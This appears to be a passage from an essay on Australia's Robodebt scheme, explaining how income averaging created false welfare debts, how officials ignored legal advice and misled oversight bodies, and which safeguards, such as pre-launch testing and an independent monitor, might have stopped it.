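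In a simplified example, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly declares no income while receiving A$500 a fortnight in benefits. The software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives an income of A$1,000 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, the person seems to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The department demands back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a total of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

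Before the scheme, staff usually investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government later accepted that debts based only on averaging had no legal basis. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million.

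In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing for the minister in early 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to the cabinet shortly afterwards, which promised savings of more than A$1 billion, said no new legislation was necessary. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the proposal had misled the cabinet, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

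Staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services in early 2017 to explain how the process was producing false debts. The department treated such objections as misunderstandings or communication problems. Its staff could see that individual debts were wrong but had no authority to stop the calculation that produced them.

Outside checks failed because the departments controlled what others learned. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the case never reached a level at which the tribunal published its decisions, and the department kept raising debts the same way. The Ombudsman investigated that year, but the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legal basis.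 In 2018, an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version. The department did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful.

An official inquiry eventually found, in September 2024, that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct. Most of them had left the service by then and faced no formal penalty. In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

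A public register would have listed Robodebt without revealing that it was unlawful, and a bias audit would not have tested whether it was lawful. The officials who told the cabinet that no new law was needed would probably have repeated that answer in an impact assessment. A reviewer who saw only the averaged income would have confirmed the debts.

A test before launch would have had a better chance. The department had years of past investigations in which staff had collected real payslips. It could have applied averaging to a few hundred of those cases and counted the false debts. Green's public stage would also have helped if it had forced the government to publish the 2014 legal advice. Governments normally keep such advice secret, so the law would have had to require its release.

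An independent monitor could still have limited the damage once the scheme was running. If the department had been required to send it every tribunal decision against the department and every legal opinion, including drafts, the monitor would have had grounds to suspend averaging in 2017, more than two years before the government did. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. To stop another Robodebt, that body would also need the power to suspend a scheme even when a minister was counting on its savings.
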